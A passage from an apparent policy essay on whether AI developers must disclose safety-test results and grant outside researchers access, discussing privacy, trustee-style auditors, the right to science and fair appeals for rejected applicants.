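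An AI law could take the same approach by listing in advance a few facts that a company can't keep secret, such as the kind of harm a test revealed and whether the company has fixed the cause. The company could still keep its training methods secret. The law would also need to require testing, because otherwise a company could avoid disclosure by not running tests.

Privacy is a stronger reason for refusal. A company's logs may contain users' conversations about an illness or a divorce, and the people who wrote them didn't agree to let an outside researcher read them. Training data can also include personal information, which testers can sometimes get a model to repeat. Evaluators can reduce the problem by using invented conversations or removing names, though other details may still identify someone.

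Unlike the three grounds above, privacy law gives individuals a claim directly against private companies. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a user can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about her. She could get her own chats this way, but not another user's chats or the results of a model's virology test.

People's interest in not being harmed gives them a claim to a warning, but it also counts against publishing instructions for causing the harm. A patient with the vulnerable insulin pump needs the warning but does not need the prompts that made the model attack it.

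The UN committee's test for limiting the right to science is a sensible way to weigh these interests, although it was written for states. A restriction must have a basis in law and serve the general welfare. It must also do more good than harm and be the least restrictive measure that would reasonably achieve its aim. A flat refusal fails that test if the developer could protect the same interest by removing a few pages, waiting a month, or letting the researcher read the document under supervision.

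### Could a trustee look on everyone's behalf?

A doctor examines an airline pilot, and passengers rely on the medical certificate without reading the pilot's file. Similarly, an inspector could examine a developer's tests on behalf of everyone who might be in danger, without giving each of them the documents. This would satisfy a claim to a warning, since each person needs only the warning itself.

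*Guerra* shows how such an arrangement can fail. Officials had the factory's safety report for years, supposedly for the public's benefit, and the residents learned nothing from it. To meet other people's claims, a trustee must be independent of the company, see all the relevant evidence and tell people in time for them to act. Somebody must also be able to hold the trustee to account, as beneficiaries can in ordinary trust law by going to court.

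The existing candidates meet only some of these conditions. An Illinois auditor will see the evidence, but the developer chooses the auditor and citizens can't sue either of them. The European Commission is independent and has wide powers, but it has no duty to publish what it finds. As for voluntary checks, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies and found no mention of any having commissioned independent experts to review its internal tests of its flagship models for dangerous capabilities. The institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, before OpenAI signed its agreements with outside assessors.

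However, a trustee can't exercise someone else's liberty. If a developer banned all outside attacks on its chatbot because an auditor had already tested it, researchers would lose a freedom they had, and everyone would lose the chance to learn what the auditor missed. The ban would be unjustified even if the auditor were excellent. Outsiders have no such freedom with an unreleased model, so they give up much less by relying on a trustee.

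### What a refused applicant is owed

Researchers who aren't entitled to access may still be entitled to a fair decision on their application. Longpre and colleagues report that some applicants to researcher programmes received no reply or no reasons, and that many people believed it helped to know someone at OpenAI. They think a backlog of applications and too few staff to read them may be part of the cause. They propose that companies publish their selection criteria, reply within a set time, explain each decision and allow appeals.

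Published criteria let applicants find out what they lack before they spend weeks on a proposal, and make discrimination easier to detect. The UN committee wants states to ensure that laboratories and other private bodies don't apply discriminatory criteria. If a developer rejected a researcher solely because of her nationality, she might have grounds to complain of discrimination, but she would have none if it rejected her for poor security.

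A developer that rejects an applicant should tell her whether she was unqualified or was qualified but there was no room. An unqualified applicant can then try to fix the problem, and a qualified one can apply again. This needn't take much staff time. Explaining 1,000 decisions at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, or about six weeks for one person. If the full reason is sensitive, for instance because it relies on intelligence about the applicant's funder, the developer could give her the gist and show the rest to whoever hears the appeal.

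The reviewer should be independent of the developer, and should check whether the developer followed its own criteria and considered the evidence. A reviewer who finds a mistake could require a new decision without making the technical judgement themselves. Researchers who seek platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act have a stronger position, because they can challenge a refusal in court.

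Appeals about access to unreleased models have to be quick, because outside testers often get only a few weeks. If testing ends before an appeal is decided, the fairest remedy is usually priority in the next round. Delaying the release or removing a team that has already started work would penalise people who had no part in the mistake.

Unlike an applicant, a researcher whose account the company suspends loses access she already had. The company should therefore have to justify the suspension, and should restore the account during the appeal unless it can point to a specific danger.
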